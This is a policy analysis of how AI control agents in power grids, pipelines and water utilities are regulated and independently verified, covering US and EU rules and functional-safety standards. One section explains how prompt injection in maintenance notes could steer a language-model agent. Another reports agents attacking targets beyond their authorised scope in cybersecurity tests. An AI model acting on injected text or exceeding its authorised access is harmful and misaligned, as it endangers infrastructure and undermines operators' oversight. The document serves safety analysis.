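In *Virtualization Reliability Standards* (2026), FERC approved 11 modified CIP standards, four new definitions and 18 modified definitions on 19 March 2026. The changes concern virtualisation, in which several simulated computers share one physical machine. Morgan Lewis' *Virtualization in the CIP Environment* (2026) explains that the older standards largely assumed separate physical devices. With virtualisation, an agent's software could share a machine with the run-time checker that is supposed to be separate from it. The new definitions give companies a clearer way to protect shared infrastructure and the interfaces used to manage it, but they don't require the agent and the checker to run on different machines.

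FERC was concerned about the phrase "per system capability" in the new standards, which lets companies decide for themselves that a system can't meet a requirement. It told NERC to oversee how companies use these exceptions. A verifier should ask whether the agent's computers rely on such an exception, particularly for logging.

The date when the new standards take effect is in some doubt. Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Approves Virtualization CIP Reliability Standards and Definitions* (2026) gives 1 April 2028, but also says that they start in the first calendar quarter that is 24 months after 26 May 2026, which would be 1 July 2028.

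FERC also approved CIP-003-11, which strengthens the rules for low-impact systems. T&D World's *FERC Approves Rules to Strengthen Reliability of American Power Grid* lists new password protections for remote users and a duty to detect intrusions. An earlier version extended controls on vendors' remote access to these systems, according to Morgan Lewis' *FERC Approves Vendor-Focused Cybersecurity Protections for Low-Impact Systems* (2023). A third approval, CIP-002-8, came with a revised definition of a control centre.

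According to FERC, CIP-003-11 is meant to address the risk of a coordinated attack on many small systems. An agent could have the same effect without an attack. If the vendor's staff logged in correctly and installed a faulty update that made all 60 batteries in the earlier example discharge at the wrong moment, there would be no intrusion to detect.

### Pipelines

TSA's cybersecurity directives apply to a pipeline company only if TSA has notified it that it is critical. TSA (2026) said in a January statement that about 100 of more than 2,200 companies are covered, but those 100 carry 85% of the country's natural gas and hazardous liquids.

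The 2024 directive covers any system that could disrupt operations if someone compromised it, which would almost certainly include a closed-loop agent. The company would have to separate the agent's network from its office network, limit the agent's access to what it needs, monitor its connections and keep logs long enough to investigate an incident. The company would also have to restrict shared accounts to those critical for operations, so it would struggle to justify letting operators use the agent's login. It remains solely responsible for compliance even if it outsources some of this work to a security provider.

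TSA approves each company's security plan and inspects against it, so someone outside the company checks these measures. The company must assess at least a third of the measures each year and all of them within three years, and review its network design every two years. TSA expects to send two inspectors to each company every year, for 24 hours of work each.

TSA may ask for up to 24 hours of recorded network traffic, which could include 17,280 commands from an agent that acts every five seconds. A verifier could compare these commands with recorded pressures to see whether the agent respected its limits, but TSA inspectors check compliance with the directive, which sets no pressure limits.

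Retraining an agent would probably not need TSA's approval either. A company must ask to amend its plan if it changes its approved security measures for 45 days or more, and it must ask within 50 days after the change. Installing new weights on the same computer changes how the pipeline runs but doesn't change those measures. Connecting the agent to a vendor's server, however, could well require an amendment.

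TSA has since replaced the 2024 directive with 02F, which it lists as effective from 3 May 2025. A summary by the security company Dragos, *TSA Security Directive Pipeline-2021-02F* (2025), shows the same main measures. The 2024 version was issued for one year, so a company should check which version applies and when it expires. TSA proposed permanent rules in *Enhancing Surface Cyber Risk Management* (2024), but they were still a proposal in June 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cybersecurity* (2026).

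### Water systems

US water utilities have much lighter duties. America's Water Infrastructure Act of 2018 requires community systems that serve more than 3,300 people to assess their risks, including those to electronic and automated systems, and to prepare an emergency plan. They must review both at least every five years and certify to the EPA that they have done so. They don't submit the assessment itself, so the EPA doesn't learn whether it mentions an agent. Smaller community systems, which are the great majority, are exempt.

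The EPA tried to go further in March 2023 by telling states in a memorandum to examine cybersecurity during sanitary surveys. Missouri, Arkansas and Iowa sued, arguing that the EPA had imposed a new duty without following the proper procedure, and two water industry associations joined them. A federal appeals court put the memorandum on hold that July, and the EPA withdrew it in October.

The states' procedural objection was reasonable, and many survey inspectors had little training in cybersecurity. But the withdrawal left most small systems with no routine outside check on who can connect to their pumps. Restoring that check would not show whether an agent chooses a safe dose, although an inspector who asked for a list of remote connections would probably learn that the agent exists.

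### The EU rules and IEC 62443

The EU's NIS2 directive covers energy, drinking water and other sectors, and applies mainly to medium-sized and large organisations. Member states must require these organisations to manage cyber risks through measures such as access control, supply-chain security and secure software development. Authorities can order independent security audits of the most important organisations, which is more outside checking than most US water systems face.

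NIS2 also defines an incident more broadly than the US rules do. Its definition covers events that compromise data or the services that computer systems provide. An organisation's early warning must state whether it suspects an unlawful or malicious act, which implies that some incidents involve neither. A utility whose agent shut down a town's water supply by mistake might therefore have to send an early warning within 24 hours and a final report about a month later. Such a report could help a verifier, but only after a serious disruption.

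The EU's network code on cybersecurity, Regulation 2024/1366, adds rules for cross-border electricity flows. Authorities identify companies by how badly a cyberattack on them could disrupt those flows. The most critical companies face the strictest controls and must have their compliance verified. A transmission operator such as RTE is an obvious candidate. The code would require RTE to protect its zonal controller from tampering, but the system-operation guideline covers whether the controller keeps lines within their ratings.

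IEC 62443 is an international series of standards for securing industrial control systems, and it is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it. A company divides its equipment into zones, controls the connections between them and sets a target security level from 1 to 4 for each zone. The levels describe the attacker that a zone should withstand, from someone who causes a breach by accident at level 1 to a skilled, well-funded and highly motivated attacker at level 4. They differ from the safety integrity levels used for protective functions, and a level 4 certificate does not cover the quality of an agent's decisions.

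One requirement in the series, in Part 3-3, does apply to the control decisions themselves. It requires a control system to validate the content of inputs that directly affect its actions, and its guidance mentions set-points. A pumping station could meet this requirement by rejecting any set-point outside 40 to 68 bar. That would block some bad commands regardless of who sent them, but fixed limits don't account for the state of the plant.

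### The joint guidance of December 2025

On 3 December 2025, CISA and its partners, including cybersecurity agencies from Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the UK, published guidance on AI in operational technology. The guidance is voluntary and does not override existing requirements. It is still the most specific official advice on the subject, and it goes beyond access control in several places.

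CISA recommends limiting active control by AI without a human in the loop, because of concerns about safety and delays. If a system only gives advice, operators can put its recommendations through their existing process for approving changes. Where AI updates the control logic itself, the guidance suggests using safety thresholds, other sensors or changes in the plant's state to trigger human intervention. This seems more workable than asking a person to approve 720 actions an hour, but a verifier then has to test the triggers. The guidance is stricter about language models, which it says "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these environments.

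Under the guidance, companies should preferably push data out of the control network to the AI system, so that the AI has no permanent way in. Where the data go to a business network, the guidance recommends one-way transfer. This suits advisory mode well, since a person can read the advice and enter the command. A closed-loop agent has to send commands to the equipment, so if it runs outside the control network, it needs the inbound path that the guidance is meant to avoid. A company could instead run the agent inside the control network, or allow a narrow path that carries only set-points and ends at the run-time checker. Even with the narrow path, a vendor-hosted closed-loop agent fits the guidance poorly.

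The guidance recommends logging the AI's decisions under an identity distinct from those of people and ordinary machines, so that an investigator can trace them and tell, for example, whether the AI opened a valve. It also recommends logging inputs and outputs, which the grid operating standards and pipeline control-room rules don't specifically require for an agent.

Under the guidance, companies should set thresholds at which a non-AI system takes over, for example when the agent's outputs fall below a required level of performance or safety. The guidance gives no figures, understandably for advice that covers everything from dams to factories, but a company could therefore meet its wording with a threshold so loose that it never triggers. To test the switch, a verifier needs to know the threshold and the time allowed for the switch, and needs evidence that the non-AI system still works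 after months of disuse.

In the guidance, CISA acknowledges that international technical standards for AI are mostly designed for ordinary IT, and that AI may not meet the safety standards of critical infrastructure. CISA also says it is an open question whether tools for explaining AI decisions are adequate for operational technology. The guidance lists three European documents on securing AI, but no established standard that an operator could follow to test a pipeline agent.

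In a summary of the guidance it co-wrote, the NSA (2025) advises using AI only where clear benefits outweigh the risks. For a small utility with a working pump schedule, that could reasonably mean not installing an agent.

### False inputs through permitted channels

An agent can also break a limit because someone has manipulated its input data. The false value may come from a compromised sensor or an outside data feed that the agent is allowed to use. The agent then sends a command that would be sensible if the value were true. Its access controls can all work and still let the command through, because the login is valid, the software is unchanged and the command comes from the right computer. If the false data also enter the agent's training set, its behaviour may stay wrong after the sensor is fixed.

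Language-model agents are also vulnerable because they read instructions and data in the same form. A maintenance note or a supplier's document could contain text that the agent treats as an order, a problem known as prompt injection. The note's writer may have been authorized to write notes but not to operate a pump. Developers train models to resist such text, but Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned in December 2025 that the problem may never be fully solved.

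Physical quantities are harder to falsify consistently than a single reading. State estimation and mass balance can reveal a reading that doesn't fit the others, and a pump's electricity use is another useful check:

electrical power = pressure rise × flow / efficiency

Suppose oil enters a pump at 39 bar and leaves at 69 bar, with a flow of 1,000 m³ an hour and an overall efficiency of 80%. The pump should use about 1,040 kW. If a falsified sensor shows 62 bar at the outlet, the same calculation gives about 800 kW. An electricity meter that doesn't send its data through SCADA would still show about 1,040 kW, revealing the discrepancy. This check would miss an error of 1 bar, because that changes the calculated power by only about 3%, and wear and changes in the oil can alter efficiency by as much.

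Frequency is nearly the same throughout an interconnected power grid, so a verifier can compare the agent's frequency reading with one from a meter hundreds of kilometres away. At a waterworks, a technician can test the chlorine with a portable kit.

None of these would detect a misleading instruction in a text the agent reads, but they can show its effect, such as a valve that opened when no measurement justified opening it. The verifier could then replay the decision with and without the text. To prevent the violation, the run-time checker has to enforce the limit whatever the agent has read, using measurements that whoever wrote the instruction couldn't have altered.

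### Agents that acted outside their authorised scope

In 2026, developers and the UK's AI Security Institute reported that general-purpose agents had gone beyond what their users authorised. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) covers an attack by agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). The Institute tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with OpenAI's cybersecurity safeguards switched off and found that it attacked simulated targets outside its assignment in 29.2% of runs, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026).

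These agents were language models with broad access to software tools, working on cybersecurity tasks. A small neural network that can only output a voltage set-point could not do anything similar, and neither could RTE's optimiser. The 29.2% figure also does not estimate how often a language model would misbehave in a control room, where the task, tools and safeguards would differ.

The reports are a good reason not to treat a written instruction such as "use only these three pumps" as an access control for a language-model agent that can call tools on a control network. The company should give the agent credentials that work only for those three pumps, and the verifier should confirm that a fourth pump rejects the agent's commands.

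## Functional-safety standards and the EU AI Act

Functional safety is the branch of engineering concerned with equipment that acts when something else has gone wrong, such as a trip that stops a pump when the pressure gets too high. The standards for designing such trips don't support the argument that a good trip will stop anything dangerous and so makes checking the control agent unnecessary.

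IEC 61508 is the general international standard for functional safety, and IEC 61511 adapts it for process plants, including many pipeline stations and waterworks. Both are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them, although safety regulators often treat them as good practice. The relays that protect power lines mostly have their own standards.

### From a hazard to a safety integrity level

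A company that follows IEC 61511 starts by listing what could go wrong, how bad it would be and how often it would happen without protection. Suppose a control failure at a pumping station could burst the pipe, and the company will accept one burst in 1,000 years. According to its records, the ordinary control system lets the pressure reach a dangerous level about once in ten years.

The engineers then add a separate protective function, with its own pressure sensor, logic and shut-off valve. Each occasion on which this function has to act is called a demand. To meet the target, the function may fail on at most 1% of demands:

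0.001 bursts a year ÷ 0.1 demands a year = 0.01

Engineers express this requirement as a safety integrity level (SIL):

| SIL | Chance of failing on demand | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

The standards rate a function by its chance of failing on demand if it faces no more than one demand a year, and by its dangerous failures per hour if it acts more often or continuously. A trip that fails 5 times in 1,000 demands is in the SIL 2 range and meets the company's target.

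To claim a SIL, the company needs hardware with a low failure rate. It must also follow set methods for specifying, writing and testing the software, because a programming error causes the same failure every time. It then has to test the trip at regular intervals and reassess it after changes.

### How an agent changes the arithmetic

The rate of accidents depends on the trip and on whatever makes the trip necessary:

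hazard rate = demands per year × chance that the trip fails on demand

| Controller | Demands per year | Trip fails | Hazard rate per year | One burst every |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary control | 0.1 | 5 in 1,000 | 0.0005 | 2,000 years |
| Agent | 2 | 5 in 1,000 | 0.01 | 100 years |

The trip is unchanged, but the hazard rate is twenty times higher and the station now misses its target by a factor of ten.

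The simple multiplication overstates the agent's effect somewhat because it can count the same broken trip twice. If the company tests the trip once a year and repairs it after the first burst, the hazard rate with the agent is about 0.0057 a year, which is still about 12 times the rate under ordinary control.

At two demands a year, the company has to use the hourly measure. If a trip tested once a year has an average failure probability of 0.005, it fails dangerously about 0.01 times a year, or 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ times an hour. That is just inside the SIL 1 range, so connecting the agent has also moved the trip from SIL 2 to SIL 1.

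The company could install a trip that fails only once in 4,000 demands, or it could reduce the number of demands. A run-time checker that blocked 95% of the agent's dangerous actions would bring demands back to one in ten years. To choose, the company has to know how often the agent causes a demand, so someone has to check the agent.

The calculation also assumes that the agent and the trip don't fail together. Suppose they share a pressure sensor, and one in 20 of the agent's demands happens because that sensor reads too low. The trip can't respond to those demands, so they alone would cause a burst about every ten years.

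IEC 61508 already requires a company that claims a dangerous failure rate for its ordinary controls to support the figure with operating experience from a similar application, a recognised reliability analysis or an industry database. The company may not claim a rate below 10⁻⁵ an hour, about once in 11 years, unless it also builds the control system to the standard. A new agent has no operating history and the databases describe conventional equipment, so a company that simply reused the customary figure of once in ten years for an agent would have no basis for it.

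Live operation can't supply that basis quickly. By the 3/n rule, showing that an agent causes less than one demand in ten years takes about 30 years of operation without a demand. Disproving the figure is much faster, because two or more demands in the same year would have less than a 0.5% chance if the true rate were one in ten years. IEC 61511 requires operators to compare actual demand rates with the assumed ones, so a verifier can ask for the number of demands recorded.

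Trips also protect against only some violations. No trip enforces the monthly turbidity limit or the N-1 rule. An agent that often relies on relays to disconnect overloaded lines could start a cascading outage even if every relay works.

### Who may assess a protective system

IEC 61508 requires a functional safety assessment, and the assessor's minimum independence rises with the stakes. For designing and building the protective system, it depends on the SIL. For other stages, such as the hazard analysis, it depends on the possible consequences. The two scales run in parallel:

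| SIL | Possible consequences | Least independent assessor allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Minor injury | Independent person |
| 2 | Permanent injury or one death | Independent person or department |
| 3 | Several deaths | Independent department or organisation |
| 4 | Very many deaths | Independent organisation |

Where the table gives two options, the more independent one applies if the company has little experience with similar designs, or if the design or technology is complex or new. A neural network inside a SIL 2 trip would probably meet all these conditions, so someone from another department would have to assess it.

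This principle is sensible but doesn't guarantee independent verification. Even an "independent organisation" can belong to the same company if it has separate management and resources. IEC 61511 sets a lower minimum, requiring only that the assessment team include at least one senior, competent person from outside the project's design team. The assessment must happen before the hazard is present, which is more than the North American grid and pipeline control-room rules require for an agent. But it covers the protective system, so the assessor may look at the agent only as a source of demands on that system.

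### What a learned component may do

The software part of IEC 61508 advises against using AI for fault correction at SIL 2 and above, which people sometimes mistake for a general ban on AI. The practical obstacle is that the standard's methods assume an engineer can trace each requirement to a piece of code, and nobody can do that with a neural network's weights. Testing alone would also require about 3,000 independent demands without a failure to show a failure probability below 1 in 1,000, the threshold for SIL 3.

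ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), known as TR 5469, covers AI that is part of a protective function, AI that controls equipment that a conventional function protects, and AI that helps engineers design a protective function. It also has a category for AI that is outside the protective function but can affect it indirectly. An agent that changes how often a trip has to act seems to belong in that category.

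TR 5469 also sorts AI technology into three classes by how well engineers can assure it: technology they can assess with existing standards, technology that needs additional methods, and technology for which no adequate methods exist. A small voltage controller with frozen weights might be assessable with additional methods such as formal verification. There are probably no adequate methods yet for a large language model, so it shouldn't be part of a trip.

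TR 5469 is a technical report, so it gives guidance and sets no requirements, as the certification company Nemko points out. A company can't certify an agent against it. Requirements are due in a successor, TS 22440, which has three parts:

- Part 1 contains the requirements, for use alongside existing functional-safety standards. DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, a page from the German standards body, lists it as a project.
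- Part 2 contains guidance, according to BSI's *New Work Item Proposal*, from the British standards body.
- Part 3 contains examples. The comment period on its committee draft closed on 11 April 2026, according to a status page for ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*.

A committee draft can still change considerably, so a vendor that claims to follow TS 22440 should say which draft it means.

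### Which agents the EU AI Act covers

Most duties in the EU AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, apply to "high-risk" AI systems. Annex III lists high-risk uses, and its point 2, as reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, covers safety components in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure and road traffic, and in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Point 2 doesn't name oil, so it doesn't cover an agent on a crude-oil pipeline, even if that agent could cause the same kind of burst as an agent on a gas pipeline.

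An agent must also be an "AI system" for the Act to cover it. Commission guidelines from February 2025 exclude some established optimisation methods from that definition, so it is uncertain whether RTE's zonal controller counts. A 2026 amendment to the Act includes a category for AI systems "based on search and optimisation", so some optimisers evidently do count.

That amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), is known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. It took effect on 27 July 2026 and changed the definition of a safety component. The law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* explains that a component qualifies if it is intended to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property, or if its failure may endanger them, whatever its purpose.

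Under the Omnibus, systems used solely for non-safety aspects of performance optimisation, efficiency or automation are not safety components. But the next paragraph includes any system whose failure or malfunction "would endanger health and safety", so an optimiser isn't automatically exempt. A tool that schedules pumps to save electricity is not a safety component if it can at worst raise the bill, but an agent sold for the same purpose appears to be one if it could burst a gas main.

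The European Commission's interpretation seems narrower. Its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) exclude optimisers that don't directly protect the infrastructure, according to *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, a summary by the law firm McCann FitzGerald. The Commission published the draft on 19 May, seven weeks before the EU adopted the Omnibus, and kept the consultation open until 23 July. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation, as the Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) acknowledge.

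None of the water, gas or electricity examples in the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* is a closed-loop controller, so they don't settle whether one would be high-risk. The closest example is from road traffic. An AI system that monitors traffic and adjusts the lights is high-risk, but one that only analyses traffic flow is not, partly because it doesn't directly trigger changes. By analogy, an agent that sets valves in closed-loop mode would be high-risk, but the same agent in advisory mode might not be.

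The electricity examples are less consistent. A system that detects anomalies in grid data to support decisions is high-risk, but one that detects anomalies for an operator to check is not. A vendor could probably describe the same product either way.

A company could also argue that its agent can't endanger anyone because a trip would act first. It could cite the Commission's example of a maintenance tool for gas pipelines, which is not high-risk partly because existing safety systems still work independently. But that tool doesn't move valves. An agent that raises the hazard rate from 0.0005 to 0.01 a year does endanger people, even with a working trip, so the argument should fail for closed-loop agents. A court might not agree, because "would endanger" could mean that the agent's failure alone must cause the harm.

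The draft guidelines also require the company using the system to be a designated "critical entity" under a separate EU directive on the resilience of essential services, according to McCann FitzGerald. If a country designates a city's water company but not a small town's, the same agent is high-risk in the city but not covered by point 2 in the town. The vendor may not know whether a customer is designated, because customers needn't disclose this. Customers can instead use the purchase contract to require compliance with the high-risk rules.

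### Duties and dates

The provider of a high-risk system is usually the vendor, but a grid operator that develops its own agent is the provider too. The Act's main technical duties leave the provider a lot of discretion:

| Duty | What the provider must do | What remains open for a control agent |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management (Article 9) | Identify foreseeable risks throughout the agent's life, reduce them, and test against measures set in advance | The provider chooses the measures and the pass mark |
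| Logging (Article 12) | Make the agent record relevant events automatically | There is no list of fields, so a log could omit the exact set-point |
| Human oversight (Article 14) | Enable people to understand, override and stop the agent | Nobody can review an action every five seconds |
| Accuracy and robustness (Article 15) | Reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, declare it, and make the agent resilient to faults and attacks | The Act gives no figure |

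Article 14 of the Act requires that stopping the agent leave it in a safe state, so the provider has to consider the fallback. It also addresses the tendency to over-rely on automated advice. Providers and users must keep any logs they control for at least six months, only a month longer than investigators needed to collect the data on the Iberian blackout.

If an agent causes a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, the provider must report it within two days. A large company that breaks the high-risk rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

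These duties were to apply from 2 August 2026. The Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates. It did so because technical standards were late and national authorities were not yet in place.

An agent in use before December 2027 is exempt until its design changes significantly, but one intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. The exemption applies to a type of system, so a vendor that installs one agent before the deadline may keep selling identical ones afterwards. It is unclear whether retraining counts as a significant design change. If it doesn't, an agent could stay exempt for years even if monthly retraining changes its behaviour.

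Agents that do have to comply need a new assessment after a "substantial modification". If an agent continues to learn after installation, changes that the provider planned and documented in the original assessment don't count as substantial. This resembles the FDA's change plans for medical devices, but the FDA authorises those plans, whereas the provider of a control agent would approve its own.

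### Self-assessment under Article 43

Before a high-risk system goes on the market, the provider must show that it meets the Act's requirements. Some products need assessment by a notified body, an outside organisation approved by a national authority. Article 43(2) doesn't provide for one in critical infrastructure, so the provider checks its own quality management system, technical documentation and development process, then signs a declaration that the system complies.

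The Omnibus replaced Article 43(3) but did not change this rule. Its new list of categories for notified bodies confirms that the rule still applies, because the only Annex III systems listed are biometric ones, such as remote identification.

The Act therefore requires less independence for a high-risk grid agent than IEC 61508 does for a SIL 1 trip. The trip's assessor must have no responsibility for its design, but under the Act the engineer who trained the agent could also assess it. If the operator built the agent, one company can be the operator, developer and assessor.

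AI in regulated products may be an exception. If a learned component were part of a pressure-safety device in a compressor station, the law on pressure equipment might require assessment by a notified body. Under the Omnibus, a provider must follow the product's procedure when a system falls under both sets of rules. The exception is unlikely to cover software that sends set-points from a control room.

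Self-assessment requires outsiders to take the operator's word, but there are reasonable arguments for it. A transmission operator's engineers probably understand their grid better than anyone else, and a certifier that knows nothing about power flow might add cost without finding any errors. The Act limits outside assessment at first on the grounds that product certifiers had little experience with AI when the EU passed it, but that inexperience is a reason to train them.

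### Whether other authorities fill the gap

Supporters can reply that the agent will face outside scrutiny anyway. Sector regulators already enforce limits on voltage, pressure and water quality, and each EU country must have a market surveillance authority to enforce the AI Act. The market surveillance authorities can inspect companies and get full access to a system's technical documentation and its training and testing data. They can also demand the source code if they need it to assess compliance and other checks haven't been enough.

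Those powers are probably stronger than any a private verifier could negotiate. The EU's AI Office supervises most systems that an AI company builds on its own general-purpose model, but the Omnibus leaves those used in critical infrastructure to national authorities. The stated reason is that some sectors have their own supervision. An authority that works with the energy regulator could understand both the grid and the agent.

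However, neither kind of authority has to examine an agent before it enters closed-loop mode. EU grid law has no separate rules for AI, and market surveillance mostly begins once a product is on sale. An authority also has to choose which products to examine. If a country had 200 high-risk agents and its authority examined five a year, it would check each agent about once every 40 years. The authority could start with the riskiest, but it would judge risk largely from the providers' own documents and incident reports.

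The access rules also don't mention a neural network's weights, which a formal proof requires. An authority could argue that the weights are part of the documentation or the code, but a provider might contest this. Agents in critical infrastructure are listed in national registers instead of the public EU database, so researchers and customers may not learn that an agent exists. There are security reasons for keeping these registers private, but doing so leaves the authority as the only outsider who can ask questions about an agent.

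The reply is therefore right about the power to investigate after something goes wrong, but much weaker on checking beforehand. Article 43(6) lets the Commission extend outside assessment to the critical-infrastructure category without a new law, though it would also have to add a category for notified bodies that specialise in infrastructure. Until then, a company that wants an independent assessment has to require it in the purchase contract, which can also require the vendor to hand over the agent's weights and its expected demand rate on each trip.

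## Who would do the checking, and with what access

A purchase contract can require an independent assessment of a control agent. The regulator's own engineers could carry it out, as could an accredited outside assessor or a shared public test facility. The operator could also assess itself and let outsiders audit the result.

| Arrangement | Independence | Skill | Cost | Speed | Liability for a missed fault |
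|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator's engineers | High | Know the rules; few AI specialists | Salaries, paid by taxpayers or a levy | Slow if there is a queue | Operator stays liable; regulators are hard to sue |
| Accredited assessor | Depends on who chooses and pays it | Can specialise | A fee for each assessment | Weeks | Contracts usually cap the assessor's share |
| Shared test facility | High | Strong on simulation, weak on any one plant | High to build, low per test | Depends on bookings | Facilities usually accept none |
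| Self-assessment with audits | Low | Best knowledge of the plant | Lowest | Fastest | Operator |

### Precedents from other industries

In Britain's nuclear industry, specialists at the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) examine each reactor's safety case, and a company can't build without ONR's permission. ONR charges companies for the time this takes. Its assessment of one Chinese design, the UK HPR1000, lasted from January 2017 to February 2022. Assessing an agent that schedules pumps would be a far smaller job, but a vendor that retrained the agent every month would have produced about 60 versions in that time.

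A regulator could manage the workload of assessing agents if they rarely changed. Suppose a country has 200 closed-loop agents and each assessment takes an engineer two weeks. Annual assessments would occupy about nine engineers, but assessing every agent after each quarterly retraining would occupy about 36. Regulators would compete with AI companies to hire them. In late 2026, an independent review of Ofgem's skills stressed the need for more specialists in data, digital technology and engineering, which Ofgem acknowledged in its response.

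The EU uses accredited assessors for many medical devices. In 2010, French inspectors found that the manufacturer PIP had been filling breast implants with industrial silicone. TÜV Rheinland, a German certification company, had approved PIP's quality system but had not tested the implants, and lawsuits over its liability lasted more than a decade. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2017 that such an assessor had no general duty to test products or make unannounced visits, but had to act on signs of a problem. EU law now requires unannounced audits of manufacturers at least once every five years.

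An assessor could make the mistake of examining how a vendor manages AI without testing the control agent itself. Ofgem's *AI assurance* (2026) lists the international standard ISO/IEC 42001 as a possible aid to good practice, but the standard covers the management of AI systems. A certificate under it doesn't show that an agent keeps a pump below a pressure limit such as 68 bar.

A vendor that chooses its own assessor can also keep trying assessors until one approves the agent. If each of five assessors has a 20% chance of missing a certain defect, and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one misses it is 67%. The regulator could prevent this by assigning the assessor and requiring vendors to disclose earlier refusals.

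Car safety offers a rough precedent for shared testing. Euro NCAP, which European governments, motoring clubs and insurers support, has published crash-test ratings since 1997. Buyers can compare cars tested in the same way, and manufacturers have redesigned cars to score better, even though a poor rating doesn't make a car illegal. Utilities could likewise use published test results to compare agents. However, a crash test is a much better guide to a car's safety on any road than a test on a simulated network is to an agent's behavior in a particular town.

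Aviation shows the appeal and the danger of letting a company assess itself. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets qualified employees of aircraft manufacturers approve designs on its behalf, because it could hardly employ enough engineers to approve them all itself. Flying became very safe under this arrangement. But Boeing employees did much of the approval work on the 737 MAX, whose control software could push the nose down because of a false reading from a single sensor. Two crashes killed 346 people, and in 2020 Congress tightened the FAA's supervision of delegated work.

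Internal auditors are a possible safeguard. The Chartered IIA, the professional body for internal auditors in the UK and Ireland, told Ofgem that internal audit gives boards independent and objective assurance. An internal auditor can find a disabled alarm that control room staff are reluctant to report, but this still isn't independent verification.

An accredited assessor assigned by the regulator is probably the best main checker for a closed-loop agent that could cause lasting harm. A shared facility could test the product first, and the regulator's engineers could repeat a random sample of the assessor's work. Self-assessment seems adequate when the worst result is a higher electricity bill. This arrangement would follow IEC 61508, which requires more independent assessment as the potential harm increases, rather than the self-assessment in the EU AI Act.

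### What each level of access can support

An assessor with no stake in the result can still establish very little without access to the right evidence.

| Access | What the verifier receives | A claim it can support | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | Measurements of the plant, ideally from the verifier's own sensors | "Pressure at this point stayed below 70 bar all year" | Whether the agent or something else kept it there |
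| Logs and a test interface | The agent's inputs and commands, and a way to send it test cases | "It fails in fewer than 1% of emergencies like these" | How it handles cases outside the test |
| Model weights and plant model | The exact neural network and a model of the equipment | "For any demand from 60% to 100%, its set-point stays below 68 bar" | Whether the model matches the real plant |

More detailed access doesn't make plant measurements unnecessary, because only they can show whether the model is right.

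A verifier using a test interface also has to confirm that the version being tested is the one running the plant, for example by replaying 1,000 inputs from the live log and comparing the outputs with the logged actions.

Tests that run over time also need a simulator, ideally not the vendor's. The IET, a professional body for engineers, told Ofgem that a technical sandbox for AI needs appropriate digital twins (detailed computer models of real equipment).

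Vendors often resist handing over an agent's weights, which may be their most valuable property. If every command passes through a run-time checker, the verifier can instead examine the checker's code, the plant model and evidence that no command bypasses the checker. The vendor can keep the neural network secret and give the verifier only its hash. Without such a checker, the verifier would need the weights to prove that the agent respects its limits, or would have to settle for a weaker claim based on tests.

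The utility's own secrets are easier to protect, because the verifier can work on the utility's premises, on a computer with no outside connection, and take away only the results. The verifier must be able to install its own software on that computer, since otherwise the utility controls the tools used to check it.

### The EU's test facilities

Three EU-funded research projects, AI-EFFECT, EnerTEF and EnergyGuard, are building places to test AI for the energy sector. They began around the end of 2024. AI-EFFECT connects existing laboratories in Denmark, Germany, the Netherlands and Portugal, and its planned test cases include grid congestion, district heating and energy communities, whose members share local power. EnerTEF and EnergyGuard also aim to give developers data, computing power and realistic settings for testing their systems.

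All three are still temporary projects, so a vendor can't assume the same facility will be available for a retest in five years. It is also unclear whether any of them has tested a closed-loop agent for an outside customer against a fixed pass mark.

A good result from any of these facilities doesn't create a legal presumption that the agent complies with the EU AI Act. The Act's preamble says that test facilities may give technical support to providers and notified bodies. Regulatory sandboxes that national authorities set up under the Act have more legal effect, because authorities must take sandbox reports into account favourably in later assessments. A vendor could include results from AI-EFFECT in its technical documentation, but would still have to show that the test covered the Act's requirements.

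### Ofgem's technical sandbox

Ofgem decided on 3 June 2026 to run a 12-month sandbox in which companies can test AI away from live equipment and real customers. Its *AI technical sandbox consultation outcome* (2026) sets targets of late autumn 2026 for the launch and early 2027 for the first tests. Ofgem doesn't appear to have published the participation guidance that must come first. It expects to publish the lessons by the end of 2027.

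The tests will cover an AI system's behaviour, performance, explanations and data feeds, and how it might fit into existing operations. Participants may use synthetic data, which would help them test for emergencies too rare to appear in their records. Many of the 32 responses to Ofgem's consultation called for testing whole workflows instead of the model alone. Workflow testing suits control agents because a good pump schedule can still arrive too late or reach the wrong pump.

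Licensed energy companies, other market participants and operators of essential services may lead a project in Ofgem's AI sandbox. Technology companies can join only as partners, although some respondents wanted start-ups to be able to lead. Ofgem's original proposal, *AI Technical Sandbox* (2026), included free participation and a steering group to oversee project selection. The criteria favour uses that are not currently possible in the live market and for which the rules are unclear, so a company that wants an independent check of an ordinary voltage controller might not get a place.

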